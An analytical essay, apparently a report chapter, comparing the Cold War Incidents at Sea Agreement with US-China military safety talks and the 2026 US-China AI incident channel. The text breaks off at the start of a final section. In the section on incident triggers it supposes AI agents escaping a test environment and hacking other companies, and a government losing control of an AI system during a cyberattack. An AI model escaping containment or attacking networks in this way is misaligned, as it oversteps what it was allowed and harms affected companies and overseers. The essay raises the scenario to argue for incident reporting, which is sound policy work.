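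Looking at particular kinds of behaviour is more helpful. Much of the agreement repeated what general law already required of captains. Pedrozo notes that governments were also rewriting the international collision rules at the time, and adopted a new version in October 1972 that took effect in 1977. An older version was already in force. The instruction to follow these Rules of the Road therefore added little on paper, but obeying them was a real change because captains on both sides had been ignoring them to play chicken.

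The ban on mock attacks went further than the collision rules, which don't cover aiming a gun at someone. Crews got useful practice from mock attacks and learned how the other side reacted. Self-interest had failed to stop these attacks for long. The lull of 1968 and 1969 was brief, while the navies' restraint after 1972 lasted much longer, which is the best evidence that they needed something like INCSEA to keep incidents down.

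The reviews produced some changes that neither navy would have made unprompted, such as the new American procedures for approaching Soviet bombers. According to McKinney, a Soviet admiral complained at the 1988 review that American voyages through waters off Crimea were "unnecessarily provocative". The American delegate, Vice Admiral Henry Mustin, agreed and advised Washington to stop them. It did so the following year, once Moscow had accepted that warships had a right to pass. This was the legal point the United States wanted, so it gave up little by ending the voyages.

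None of these changes affected anything that either government considered vital. In this sense the sceptics are right that INCSEA lasted because it demanded little. But that cannot fully explain why narrow pacts last, since the 1972 space agreement also demanded little and Washington let it lapse after ten years. A navy that gives up INCSEA loses something, because the other side's crews can start aiming their guns at its ships again the next day.

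## The attempt to repeat the design with China

American officials have spent almost thirty years trying to establish with China the kind of crisis agreements they had with the Soviet Union. The two countries now have a hotline between their leaders, another between their defence ministries, regular naval talks and written rules for encounters at sea and in the air. But they have broken off military contact several times, usually when relations were at their worst. This record offers some evidence of whether the Cold War agreements lasted because of their design or because of the countries that used them.

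### An agreement to hold meetings

U.S. Defense Secretary William Cohen and Chinese Defense Minister Chi Haotian signed the Military Maritime Consultative Agreement in Beijing on 19 January 1998. Winkler, who advised the American delegation, wrote in a 2023 article for the U.S. Naval Institute that the Americans kept "incidents at sea" out of the title because the phrase recalled the Cold War. China disliked the comparison too. According to a 2014 news report carried by U.S. Indo-Pacific Command, Beijing had long opposed an agreement on military encounters because it would make the two countries look like adversaries.

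The U.S. Department of Defense's *Agreement on Establishing a Consultation Mechanism to Strengthen Military Maritime Safety*, hosted by the Federation of American Scientists, provides for a yearly meeting of two or three days under an admiral or general, with working groups and special meetings if both sides want them. The agreement sets no rules about how close a ship may come or where it may point its guns. Winkler says the negotiators borrowed many provisions from INCSEA, but these mostly concern the meetings, such as taking turns as host and keeping the discussions confidential.

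Under the agreement, a government that cannot take part in an annual meeting only has to tell the other in writing, so it can miss a year's talks without withdrawing or clearly breaking the terms. The third annual meeting took place in April 2002 (Office of International Information Programs, 2002), more than four years after the signing.

The two sides also have to agree on the agenda. Redden and Saunders found that the Americans wanted procedures for keeping ships and aircraft apart, while the Chinese wanted to discuss broader political and military issues. U.S. Indo-Pacific Command has said that the talks "are not designed to resolve areas of disagreement", but those are what China most wants to discuss. In December 2020 the Chinese delegation failed to appear for an online meeting. The Americans accused China of ignoring the agreement, and the Chinese navy replied that the Americans had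 tried to impose their own agenda. INCSEA's reviews were less prone to such quarrels because each navy arrived with a list of complaints about particular ships and aircraft.

### Telephones instead of teleprinters

The two governments agreed in 1998 to set up a secure telephone link between their leaders, and in 2008 they added one between the defence ministries. In 2015 they adopted formal rules for using the military line in a crisis, Marine Link reported.

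The Moscow–Washington hotline carried written messages, which reached the other capital whether or not anyone there wanted to talk, whereas a telephone call fails if nobody will take it. In May 1999, during NATO's war over Kosovo, American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, which Washington said was a mistake. The Chinese president, Jiang Zemin, did not take President Bill Clinton's call until a week later. Kurt Campbell, President Joe Biden's chief adviser on Asia, said in 2021 that the hotlines to Beijing had rung for hours in an empty room.

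Chinese officials may refuse a call as a protest, or because nobody has yet authorised them to say anything. A written link would help when they lack authorisation, since Beijing could read the American account while it decided how to answer. It would help less with a protest, because a government can also show its anger by leaving a message unanswered.

### Two incidents near Hainan

On 1 April 2001 a Chinese fighter collided with an American EP-3 surveillance plane about 70 miles from Hainan. The Chinese pilot died, and China held the American plane's 24 crew members for 11 days after their emergency landing. American officials spent hours trying to reach someone in authority. Griffiths concludes that the MMCA seems to have done nothing to prevent the accident or resolve it.

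The agreement was of some use afterwards. Officers from both countries held a special meeting on Guam that September to discuss safe flying, although Washington had restricted most other military contact. But the Americans had resumed their surveillance flights in May, and the two sides still disagreed about whether to accept them.

The dispute concerns the exclusive economic zone, the waters up to 200 nautical miles from a coast in which a country controls fishing, drilling and other uses of resources. The United States and most other countries hold that foreign navies may operate there as freely as on the high seas. China argues that it has a right to limit foreign military activity in the zone to protect its security.

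In March 2009 five Chinese vessels surrounded the *Impeccable*, an American ship towing underwater listening equipment 75 miles south of Hainan. A crewman on a trawler tried to snag the equipment with a grappling hook. Griffiths adds that the Chinese shone lights on the ship's bridge at night and that a military aircraft flew low overhead. According to FAS, the United States protested, and a Chinese spokesman called its account a distortion of the facts. The confrontation prompted calls at FAS for an agreement like INCSEA.

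INCSEA's rules forbid hampering another ship or shining lights on its bridge, but they apply only to the two navies. Some of the vessels around the *Impeccable* belonged to civilian government agencies, and others were apparently private fishing boats acting under official direction. An exact copy of the 1972 text would have left China free to keep using them.

Redden and Saunders argue that better rules would not have solved the problem. Both countries already accepted the international collision regulations, and Chinese pilots had intercepted many American aircraft without incident, so they knew how to do it safely. China sometimes ignored the rules on purpose, to discourage surveillance by making it riskier. Schelling called this kind of pressure a "threat that leaves something to chance", because neither side fully controls whether an accident follows.

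### The rules of 2014

Asian and Pacific navies considered but rejected a regional version of INCSEA in 1994, though they liked its system of signals. In 2000 a working group turned the idea into a voluntary code. In April 2014, at a meeting hosted by the Chinese navy in Qingdao, 21 navies endorsed a version called the Code for Unplanned Encounters at Sea (CUES). It contains safety procedures, a basic communications plan and manoeuvring instructions (Marshall, 2014, *Pacific Naval Leaders Agree to Adopt Sea Guidelines*). The American defence analyst Michael O'Hanlon told Marine Link that such a code can only stop accidents caused by reckless or overly assertive captains.

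That August a Chinese fighter flew dangerously close to an American P-8 patrol plane near Hainan. According to The National Interest's *MOUs*, the incident pushed Washington to get an agreement in time for President Barack Obama's visit to Beijing. In November the two defence ministries signed two memoranda, one on giving notice of major military activities and the other on rules of behaviour for ships and aircraft. The second, the U.S. Department of Defense's *Memorandum of Understanding Regarding the Rules of Behavior for Safety* (2014), includes much that the MMCA lacks, such as a rule that ships should avoid simulating attacks with guns, radar or torpedo tubes. A U.S. Department of Defense supplement (2015) added rules for encounters between aircraft.

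| | INCSEA | MMCA | CUES | 2014 rules of behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parties | Two governments | Two defence ministries | 21 navies | Two defence ministries |
| Rules of conduct | Yes | None | Yes | Yes, with air rules from 2015 |
| Binding | Yes | Yes, but only to consult | No | No |
| Review | Annual navy meeting | Annual talks | None | At the MMCA talks |

On paper, then, the two countries had nearly everything in INCSEA by late 2015, though without the legal obligation. The wording was also softer. The Diplomat's *US China Military Agreements Dodge Deep Differences* (2015) points out that crews should follow some of the air rules only "to the extent practicable when compatible with mission requirements". A pilot whose mission is to drive an American plane away could claim that exception every time. (The supplement also asks aircrew to refrain from rude language and unfriendly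 gestures.)

Chinese officials complained about the spy flights during the 2014 talks, and the Americans replied that the flights would continue, according to the Lincoln Daily News. China-US Focus' *The US-China MOU on Air and Maritime Encounters* (2014) welcomed the memorandum but predicted that it would not prevent some future incidents, because the two sides still disagreed about what was lawful.

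In October 2023 the Pentagon said it had counted more than 180 risky Chinese intercepts of American aircraft in two years, more than in the previous decade. It reported a marked fall after Biden met the Chinese leader, Xi Jinping, that November. These counts come from one side and have the same weaknesses as the INCSEA figures. But the rules were the same before and after the summit, so they can't explain the fall. The most likely explanation is that Chinese crews were given different orders. Admiral Samuel Paparo, then about to take over American forces in the Pacific, said he believed the crews had been told to be more aggressive and had obeyed.

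### The suspension of August 2022

Nancy Pelosi, the Speaker of the US House of Representatives, visited Taiwan in early August 2022. China, which regards the island as its territory, called the visit a violation of its sovereignty. On 5 August it cancelled the next MMCA meetings, along with talks between regional commanders and between defence officials. In the same announcement, it suspended cooperation on drugs, crime and climate change.

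The announcement treated talks on preventing collisions like any other cooperation that China could withdraw to show displeasure. Some American officials had wanted to treat the INCSEA review the same way in 1980, but the US Navy needed the review to raise its complaints. China had less to lose by cancelling, because most of the complaints about dangerous flying came from the Americans. China's own complaint was that the American flights took place at all, and the MMCA had never been able to settle that.

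On 4 February 2023 an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon that had drifted across the United States. American officials said it was spying, while China said it was a civilian research craft that had blown off course. Lloyd Austin, the American defense secretary, immediately asked for a secure call with his Chinese counterpart, Wei Fenghe. China refused, and its defence ministry later explained that by attacking the balloon the United States had failed to create the proper atmosphere for a conversation. The Americans thought the hotline was meant for use during such tensions.

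The safety agreements were also little help with the balloon, because they covered ships and aircraft meeting in international waters and airspace, and the balloon was in American airspace for days. Diplomats did keep talking, and the American secretary of state, Antony Blinken, met China's most senior diplomat, Wang Yi, in Munich two weeks later.

In June 2023 China's new defence minister, Li Shangfu, declined to meet Austin in Singapore. The United States had sanctioned Li in 2018 over purchases of Russian weapons, and Beijing said Washington should first correct its mistakes. Military talks resumed only after Xi agreed to them at the November summit, and an MMCA working group met the following April, about 20 months after the suspension.

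It was not the first break, and the United States was responsible for one of the earlier ones.

| Break began | Who cut contact, and why | How contact resumed |
|---|---|---|
| May 1999 | China, over the Belgrade bombing | Defence talks in early 2000 |
| April 2001 | United States, over the EP-3 | Special MMCA meeting that September |
| October 2008 | China, over arms sales to Taiwan | Defence talks in February 2009 |
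| January 2010 | China, over arms sales to Taiwan | MMCA meeting that October |
| August 2022 | China, over Pelosi's visit to Taiwan | Leaders' summit in November 2023 |

Taiwan was the reason for most of the Chinese decisions. Chinese officials have also long said that American surveillance near China's coast and American legal limits on military exchanges hinder better military relations.

A smaller break followed in November 2024, when China's defence minister declined to meet Austin. *China defense minister declines US meeting, breaking military talks* (Robertson, 2024) described it as the first breakdown in a year. The Americans said the reason was a new arms sale to Taiwan. This time, however, Beijing kept the officers' annual MMCA meeting, which took place in China that same month. Washington had done much the same in 1981, when it cut back the hospitality but kept the INCSEA review.

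### Why China had less reason to cooperate

Redden and Saunders compared China in 2012 with the Soviet Union before INCSEA. Moscow had feared that a collision would escalate, had its own surveillance ships to protect, and was on better terms with Washington than before. Redden and Saunders found none of these motives strong enough in China's case.

China worried less about escalation. Its encounters with American forces had killed fewer people than those of the Cold War, and most happened in waters near China. American and Soviet ships could clash anywhere, and a clash might draw in other forces. A Chinese officer told American counterparts that China cared about the safety of its people, "but we care about national security more". Redden and Saunders thought China also believed that the Americans were more afraid of casualties, so danger would be a useful way to put pressure on them.

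American ships and aircraft regularly carried out surveillance near the Chinese coast, and China could not do the same near the American coast, so it had little to gain from a rule protecting such missions. This is the one-sided case of the harassment game, in which patience makes no difference. Restraint would have been worthwhile for China only if the expected loss from accidents was high.

The United States could have retaliated elsewhere, for example against Chinese merchant ships, since China depended on sea trade far more than the Soviet Union had. But American policy was to protect freedom of navigation, and Redden and Saunders warned that harassing Chinese ships would weaken the rules the United States wanted China to accept. They preferred to look for parallels in China's own conduct, such as its survey ships working in Japan's economic zone. China would have a reason not to interfere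 with American ships if it wanted those survey ships left alone.

Domestic politics also discouraged cooperation in China, whereas they had favored it in the Soviet case. INCSEA had given the Soviet navy prestige, but the Chinese navy gained public support and money by confronting the Americans. Chinese officials insisted that political relations had to improve before the armed forces could settle contentious issues, while the Americans hoped that practical agreements would hold despite political disputes.

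Redden and Saunders expected some of this to change within 10 to 15 years as the Chinese navy grew, a period that ends in 2027. China now has the world's largest navy by number of ships, and its intelligence ships have watched American exercises off Hawaii. The two countries' surveillance of each other is still far from equal, but China has more ships and crews in exposed places than it did when Redden and Saunders wrote.

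### The Chinese argument against safety rules

Many Chinese officials and scholars doubt that safety rules are neutral, because the United States may send more spy planes towards Hainan if it knows they will be intercepted safely. Chinese officers are often said to compare such rules to a seat belt that encourages a bad driver to speed. In June 2023, a Chinese warship cut across the bow of an American destroyer in the Taiwan Strait. The next day in Singapore, Defence Minister Li Shangfu said that the best way to avoid accidents was for foreign warships and fighters to stay away.

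The logic is sound if harassment deters flights. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a surveillance flight is worth 5 to the United States and exposes Chinese secrets worth 4 to China. If dangerous interceptions add an expected American loss of 6, the United States is better off not flying. If a safety rule reduces that loss to 1, the flight goes ahead, and China is worse off than if it hadn't signed. But if the United States would fly regardless, perhaps because it values the flight at 10, the rule does China no harm and may save one of its pilots.

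The record suggests that the Americans would fly regardless. They resumed flights within weeks of the EP-3 crew's return home, and in 2014 they told Beijing that the missions would continue. China may have reduced the number of flights in ways outsiders cannot see, but it has not stopped them. Confrontation can still benefit Beijing if it shows the public that the armed forces are defending the country, or if it helps maintain the legal claim that the Americans should not be there. Rules for meeting American planes politely in the economic zone might look like an admission that they have a right to fly there.

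### Would a Chinese INCSEA help?

Pedrozo, the retired US Navy lawyer, argued in 2012 that the United States should not want such an agreement either. He feared that it would give the Chinese navy, which was not yet a global force, prestige that the navy would use to claim a larger share of the defence budget. He also thought that the two countries' views of the law of the sea could not be reconciled and that China had broken too many promises to its neighbours. In his view, a Cold War agreement would misrepresent the relationship, and existing rules were sufficient.

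The argument about prestige is much weaker now, because the Chinese navy grew without an agreement. Pedrozo's strongest objection is that much of the harassment came from law enforcement vessels, fishing boats and small cargo ships, which a navy-to-navy agreement would not cover. Negotiators could extend the rules to coast guards, but fishing boats would be harder to cover because a government can deny giving them orders.

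Pedrozo notes that in 1960 the UN Security Council voted seven to two against a Soviet proposal to treat an American spy flight as aggression. The vote supports the American position that peacetime spying is not an attack, but it did not persuade Moscow to tolerate the flights. A legal argument that the United States finds conclusive is unlikely to change Chinese conduct either.

Winkler also thinks that the necessary mechanisms exist. His 2023 article concludes that the MMCA's meetings, the CUES signals and the 2014 rules together reproduce INCSEA's system. He blames the poor results partly on publicity. The US Navy used to stamp documents for the INCSEA reviews "FOR US-USSR EYES ONLY", and a Soviet admiral once admitted that a pilot had broken the rules and promised to punish him. The Pentagon now releases videos of Chinese pilots, and Winkler doubts that a Chinese admiral would admit fault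 after such a release. Publishing the videos may put pressure on Beijing, but it also gives up the confidentiality that made such admissions possible.

Winkler still recommends a new agreement between the American and Chinese governments. INCSEA was made at that level, whereas the arrangements with China are between defence ministries, and China's leaders have repeatedly ordered their ministry to break off contact. A leader who had personally approved an agreement might find it more embarrassing to suspend, but the evidence for this is thin. Xi and Obama announced the 2014 rules together, yet China still broke off the talks about them eight years later. Winkler also reports that Weinberger postponed even INCSEA's 1985 review from May until November to make a point.

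### The memorandum of September 2026

At their Washington summit in September 2026, Trump and Xi backed another military agreement in the same package as the AI incident channel. According to Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026), the two armed forces agreed to sign a memorandum on crisis communication and prevention "as soon as possible". ABC News described the Chinese statement as light on details. It also quoted Wang Zichen, of a Beijing think tank, who saw the emphasis on working-level talks as an effort to make the new stability depend less on the two leaders.

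Officers and officials met in Washington on 2 and 3 November to work on crisis communication. According to the American account relayed in Newsroom America's *U.S., China Hold Annual Crisis Communications Talks in Washington* (2026), they discussed additional channels and ways to communicate quickly. China's defence ministry said the talks dealt with avoiding misunderstanding and carrying out what the presidents had agreed.

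The Russian magazine *Profil*, citing the *South China Morning Post*, reported on 15 November that the two sides were hoping to finish before Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen, but that disagreements inside the American administration were slowing them down. If this second-hand report is right, Beijing is ready to sign and Washington is hesitating, which reverses their usual roles.

The leaders met in Shenzhen on 19 November. Global Times' *China, US hold military maritime safety talks in Shanghai* (2026) reports that they agreed to draw up an action plan for the relationship, and that Xi called for crisis communication mechanisms at a meeting with Trump and Putin the same day. It does not mention a signing, and there was still no report of one in early December.

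The older talks continued meanwhile. An MMCA working group met in Hawaii in May, and the annual session took place in Shanghai from 18 to 20 November. China Military Online's *China, US hold annual session of 2026 Military Maritime Consultative Agreement* (2026) reports that the two sides reviewed how they had applied the 2014 rules over the year and discussed topics for 2027. It gives the purpose of the session as carrying out the consensus between the two presidents. This fits the Chinese view that military talks follow from good political relations, and it means that the 2026 meetings do not show what will happen in the next quarrel over Taiwan.

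### When the narrow design holds

China and the Soviet Union differed in too many ways for a simple comparison to isolate one cause, so it is more useful to compare how each behaved in different places. In 1988 Soviet warships deliberately rammed American ones off Crimea, where Moscow disputed their right to sail, while INCSEA was working well on the high seas. Chinese vessels harassed American ships near Hainan during the same years that the two navies dealt with each other professionally on anti-piracy missions in the Gulf of Aden. Both countries took more risks where they rejected the American presence than where they accepted it. This suggests that legal disputes over where ships may operate matter more than anything peculiar to China or to the text of its agreements.

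A narrow safety pact therefore seems to hold best when both sides accept each other's right to be in the area, or can set that question aside. It also helps if each side has crews within the other's reach, so that both want protection, and if both fear an accident more than they hope to gain from the danger. The two sides are less likely to cancel their meetings when each brings complaints the other can act on, because they would lose a chance to resolve them. The American and Soviet navies met these conditions on the high seas in 1972. China and the United States have met them only in part, though Chinese surveillance far from home may be bringing them closer to doing so.

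The MMCA has not collapsed, but it has not survived in the way INCSEA did during the Cold War. The two governments have suspended and resumed the talks, but neither has given the three months' notice that would end the agreement. Officers could therefore start meeting again in 2024 without negotiating a new text. (INCSEA may now be in a similar state, if its reviews have lapsed since 2021.) The breaks in the table add up to roughly four years out of almost 29, but they came just after a bombing, a fatal collision and quarrels over Taiwan, when a misunderstanding was more likely than usual. The talks were available about 86% of the time, but they may have been available for a much smaller share of the dangerous moments.

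## The first US–China AI agreements and the designs proposed for them

American and Chinese talks about AI have stopped and restarted, much as the two countries' military talks did. Officials met once in 2024, and the next official dialogue came two years later. In 2026 the two governments agreed to hold regular talks and to open an incident channel, but they have published very little about how either will work. Several researchers have proposed their own designs, some modelled on the Incidents at Sea Agreement (INCSEA).

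### Geneva and Lima

The United States and China held their first intergovernmental talks on AI in Geneva on 14 May 2024. Both sides called the talks constructive, according to *Talks open window for cooperation* (Xu and Yang, 2024). But *China's readout of the first Sino-U.S. intergovernmental dialogue on AI*, published in the newsletter Geopolitechs, concludes from the Chinese Foreign Ministry's account that the two sides agreed on very little and produced nothing concrete.

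The two governments entered the talks for different reasons. China seems to have seen them mostly as part of a wider effort to steady its relations with Washington, like earlier climate talks, according to Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit*. The American side, led by the National Security Council and the State Department, wanted a specialised channel for managing AI's risks. This difference matters most when relations worsen, because a government that holds talks to improve relations then has less reason to continue them, while one that holds them to prevent accidents needs them more.

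In August 2024 the senior Chinese diplomat Wang Yi met Jake Sullivan, President Joe Biden's national security adviser, in Beijing. The Chinese press release mentioned a second round of AI talks, as Geopolitechs' *China and the US agreed to hold the 2nd intergovernmental dialogue* noted at the time, but that round never took place.

Biden and Xi Jinping reached one agreement before Biden left office. When they met in Lima on 16 November 2024, they affirmed that humans should keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons. The United States, Britain and France had already said this publicly in 2022, so the commitment was new mainly for China.

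The statement was probably a shallow commitment in Downs and colleagues' sense, since neither government is known to have planned to let a computer launch a nuclear weapon. Neither side could check whether the other was keeping it. The wording is also permissive. An officer who has four minutes to accept or reject a computer's warning of an attack still controls the decision, at least formally, and the statement does not restrict the use of AI in the warning system. But both governments made the same narrow promise, which they have not done in some of their later agreements.

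### From Beijing to Washington

A few days after Donald Trump visited Beijing in May 2026, a Chinese spokesman confirmed that the two presidents had agreed to an intergovernmental dialogue on AI (Xinhua, *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI*, 2026). *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic* described this as the likely end of a two-year freeze.

The US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, was more specific. He expected the two countries to start discussions within four to eight weeks on a "protocol" for keeping powerful AI models away from terrorists, criminals and other non-state actors. The eight weeks would have ended in July. In September Jay Kimmel, a former American diplomat, wrote in the newsletter ChinaTalk that there were still few details of the dialogue, and he urged the two leaders to offer some evidence that their officials had followed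 up.

The first follow-up that either side publicised seems to have been a meeting in New York on 20 September between Bessent and the Chinese vice-premier He Lifeng, mainly about trade. China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) mentions AI in the headline but gives it only one sentence in the text. Hürriyet Daily News' *US, China agree to open AI incident reporting channel* adds that the officials discussed sharing information about AI risks and giving early warning of threats.

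Xi made a state visit to Washington later that week, and both governments then issued statements. The table compares their wording on AI, as quoted by ChinaTechNews.

| | White House | Chinese State Council |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the technology | Super intelligence (SI) | AI |
| The dialogue | The two countries "established" it | The two sides agree on its establishment |
| Next exchange | By November 2026 | In November 2026 |
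| The channel | Agreed to establish one for SI incidents | Agree to establish one for AI incidents |

Most of these differences are trivial. The exception is the technology's name. According to *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026), the White House said the two sides had agreed to call it "super intelligence", but the Chinese text does not use the term. The White House uses it to mean ordinary AI, while most other people use "superintelligence" for a system far more capable than any human. An official who wanted to avoid reporting an accident could therefore argue that the model involved was not advanced enough to count. Nixon and Brezhnev had a similar problem with "equality", a term both governments accepted in 1972 but understood differently.

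A bigger problem is that both texts give the channel only one sentence and leave out the same details. Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026), the state news agency's report of the agreement, says nothing more about the channel.

### Shenzhen

In a New York speech on 10 November about the coming summit in Shenzhen, Bessent said he expected the two countries to exchange good practices for testing advanced models before release and for keeping humans in command of the technology, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Sharing testing practices would go well beyond warning each other about accidents. If it happens, it will be an early case of the arrangement expanding to other AI issues. Bessent also said that Americans should have "no illusions" about the two countries' differences, and that their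 approaches would not always converge.

On 16 November the US Commerce Department placed new restrictions on China's access to advanced AI chips. They covered chips in data centres outside China, where Chinese companies had been able to rent computing power. Trump and Xi met three days later for about an hour. Ng (2026), in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*, describes the two leaders holding hands and hugging briefly.

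Beijing did not cancel the meeting over the chips, although it has broken off military talks over arms sales to Taiwan. Both governments may now be keeping AI safety separate from their technological rivalry, but Xi had other reasons not to cancel. He was hosting a regional summit, and a trade truce that both leaders wanted to preserve was due to expire in January.

Trump had said in September that he was reluctant to add new guardrails on AI because he wanted to preserve American leadership, and in Shenzhen he opposed global AI rules. These positions are consistent with a channel between two governments, which is all the hotline was, but they make it unlikely that Washington will soon support a wider agreement.

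The day after the summit, Bessent told CNBC that the two presidents had agreed on human involvement in military decisions. His remarks, as reported in AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), leave unclear whether this covers all military decisions made by AI or only major ones. He first said that humans should always be involved in "any military decisions that SI makes", then that AI should not be autonomous for "major military actions", and later that no major operation should begin without a human.

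Many warships carry guns that can shoot down an incoming missile automatically, because a sailor would not have time to approve each shot. Those guns may violate the agreement if it covers any military decision, but not if it covers only major operations. The narrower reading would also allow a drone boat to decide for itself to cut across a destroyer's bow, which would have greatly concerned INCSEA's negotiators.

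Both governments included the Lima statement in their accounts of the meeting. The Shenzhen understanding covers far more, but it is publicly known only from one American official's television interview, and China does not seem to have published a matching text. On 28 November, Udinmwen (2026) reported in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither side had explained how the understanding would work, and there was still no explanation in early December. Neither government appears to have published an account of a separate AI dialogue session in November, so it is unclear whether they count the Shenzhen summit as the promised exchange. Trump and Xi are due to meet again in mid-December, at the G20 summit in Miami.

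### Triggers, staff and deadlines

Berkowitz noted in September that nobody had said which incidents would justify using the channel or what each side would have to tell the other, and this is still true.

One of the incidents that worried Kimmel was AI agents getting out of a test environment and hacking other companies. Suppose this happens at an American company, one of the victims is Chinese, and the American company shuts the agents down the same afternoon. Washington might see no reason to report a problem that is over, while Beijing might see a cyberattack from American computers and wonder whether the US government ordered it. A warning could keep a small incident like this from growing.

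Karson Elmgren and Clarissa Koh, researchers at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank, suggest a definition in *A U.S.-China Communication Channel on AI Incidents*. They define an AI incident as a single event in which an AI system's failure, misuse or unexpected behaviour endangers life or property and requires an urgent, large-scale response. They exclude slow problems, such as a model that gradually becomes less reliable. Their definition would keep trivial reports out of the channel, but the hacking case probably would not meet it. A lower threshold for cross-border incidents would cover that case.

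Nobody has said who will staff the channel. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* names nine American bodies that could contribute, including the Treasury and the National Security Agency, but finds that none is clearly responsible for testing models, deciding on their release or conducting diplomacy with China. Responsibility is similarly unclear within the Chinese government.

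So far Bessent and He have handled much of the subject alongside tariffs and farm exports. They are senior enough to secure an initial agreement. But a finance ministry is an odd place to send an urgent message about a malfunctioning model, and a channel run by trade negotiators could be used as leverage in a trade dispute. By contrast, the naval officers who ran INCSEA had their own reasons to keep the reviews going when the politicians were angry.

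There is also no public deadline for a reply. Elmgren and Koh point out that calls on the existing telephone link between the two defence ministries need 48 hours' notice. In June 1967, Kosygin's teleprinter messages usually reached the White House within minutes. An AI system attacking computer networks could do most of its damage long before 48 hours had passed, so an AI channel that copied the defence link would be useful mainly for explaining afterwards what had happened.

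### A standing dialogue about incidents

Elmgren also worked on a broader plan with Sarah Godek. In Godek and Elmgren's *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, a 2026 proposal also from IAPS, the two governments would hold regular meetings under representatives appointed for the purpose. The dialogue would do four things:

- agree on definitions and categories of AI risks and incidents;
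- share information routinely about risks, incidents and each country's rules;
- set procedures for notifying each other of an incident;
- consult after an incident and review what happened.

The last of these is closest to INCSEA's annual review. It would let officials discuss particular cases and, over time, work out what a vague phrase such as "serious incident" covers, as the navies did for "well clear". Agreeing on terms matters more for AI than it did at sea, because captains already shared an international code of signals and a body of law about collisions, while American and Chinese officials have no equivalent vocabulary. Kimmel warns that Xi's phrase "secure and controllable" may refer to protecting China's own technology from foreigners, whereas an American would take it to mean protecting users from the technology.

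Godek and Elmgren take their format from the Military Maritime Consultative Agreement (MMCA) and argue that such dialogues last when the meetings are regular, the scope is narrow and both sides see some value in them. The MMCA is an awkward example because China suspended the talks in 2022, although they were regular and fairly narrow, as it had less to gain from them than the Americans did.

Demands for concessions may be less of a problem in AI agreements. Elmgren and Koh think the best protection against one side demanding concessions for taking part is for both sides to fear AI accidents about equally, and they see some signs of this. The Trump administration tightened its oversight of advanced models after Anthropic gave only limited access to a powerful model called Mythos. Xi has spoken of "technological loss of control", and in 2025 China put AI security incidents in its national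 emergency plan, alongside earthquakes and epidemics.

The proposed channel would be smaller than the full dialogue. It would carry voluntary, technical messages about incidents and impose no enforceable duties. Officials would use it for routine exchanges between emergencies, much as the hotline's operators sent each other test messages every hour. The State Department might run the American side with support from the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which tests advanced models for the government. China's Foreign Ministry might work with the Cyberspace Administration, the country's main AI regulator.

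Elmgren and Koh prefer civilian agencies because governments often cut military contacts first in a quarrel. The argument has some merit, but governments sometimes cut civilian contacts at the same time. In August 2022 Beijing suspended climate talks along with military ones.

They also want to keep the channel away from attribution (who is responsible for an attack) and to leave clearly hostile acts by a state to other channels. This would keep the exchanges technical. But in the first hours of an AI-run cyberattack, the government under attack may not know whether it is facing an accident or a hostile act, and it will most want to know who is responsible. Johnson's message about the *Liberty* was valuable because it told Moscow what the American aircraft were doing there. An AI channel would likewise need to let a government say, at a minimum, that a system is its own, that it has lost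 control of the system and that it did not order the attack.

Negotiators also have to choose how many subjects to take on at the start. In July 2026 the Washington think tank Brookings recommended beginning with a few narrow technical risks. It thought that red lines and limits on releasing models might come later, once there was some trust, and that any talks on export controls should be separate. Kimmel asked seven former American officials who had negotiated with China, and six people involved in unofficial AI talks, to rate twelve topics for their value and their chances of progress. Both groups thought cooperation valuable. The former officials thought progress more likely than not on only two topics, nuclear risk and using AI to repair weaknesses in widely shared software. The other group was more hopeful about nearly every topic.

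The thirteen people were Kimmel's contacts and their referrals, so they are not a representative sample. The gap between the groups is still interesting because the pessimists were the ones who had negotiated with Chinese officials. They may have been discouraged by failures on subjects that have little to do with AI, or they may know how these talks usually go.

### Rules for uncrewed craft

According to *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026), Michael Horowitz and colleagues suggested confidence-building measures for military AI in 2020, under which leading countries would be more open about their research. The following year, Horowitz and Paul Scharre went further in *AI and International Stability* and proposed an international autonomous incidents agreement based on INCSEA.

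The proposed rules for how autonomous craft should behave near foreign forces address a problem that the 1972 negotiators did not have. When two crewed ships get too close, one captain can radio the other and ask what is happening. Two autonomous vessels may react to each other's movements in ways that neither navy planned, with nobody on board to notice that something has gone wrong. The rules would help the designers of these craft as well as the crews who meet them.

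Lauren Kahn took up the proposal in a 2023 essay for *Foreign Affairs*, "Ground Rules for the Age of AI Warfare". In 2024 Tom Shugart, a former American submarine officer, proposed a more modest version in the CNAS study *Uncrewed but Confident*, which recommends extending the existing US–China rules to uncrewed craft rather than negotiating a new agreement from scratch.

CNAS and Stanford University's Hoover Institution explored such rules in a table-top exercise, in which players discussed how to respond to an invented confrontation between American and Chinese forces that included uncrewed craft. Adopting such rules could be worthwhile even if China does not comply with them, because caution on one side alone may make a collision less likely.

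Some invented numbers show how that could be true. Suppose a close encounter between two uncrewed craft ends in a collision 4% of the time if neither side follows the rules, 2% if only the Americans do and 1% if both do. The Americans would then get two-thirds of the reduction in collisions by themselves. They would also have a published standard to cite when they complained about Chinese behaviour. Restraint would have a drawback if Chinese forces took advantage of it, for example by crowding American craft out of an area. A game can reveal how its players expect China to behave, but it can't test whether those expectations are correct.

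No two governments have signed an autonomous incidents agreement. The nearest thing to a follow-up is a political declaration on responsible military use of AI, which the United States launched in 2023 and more than fifty countries have endorsed. China has not endorsed it, and it sets no rules for encounters at sea. Godek and Elmgren's plan keeps part of the idea, since it would leave military AI in the physical world to the MMCA and other defence channels. But there is no sign that the MMCA talks in Shanghai in November 2026 extended the 2014 rules of behaviour to uncrewed craft.

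### How the new channel compares with INCSEA

The AI incident channel compares less favorably with INCSEA than with the hotline, the popular comparison, because INCSEA has a full text and many years of practice.

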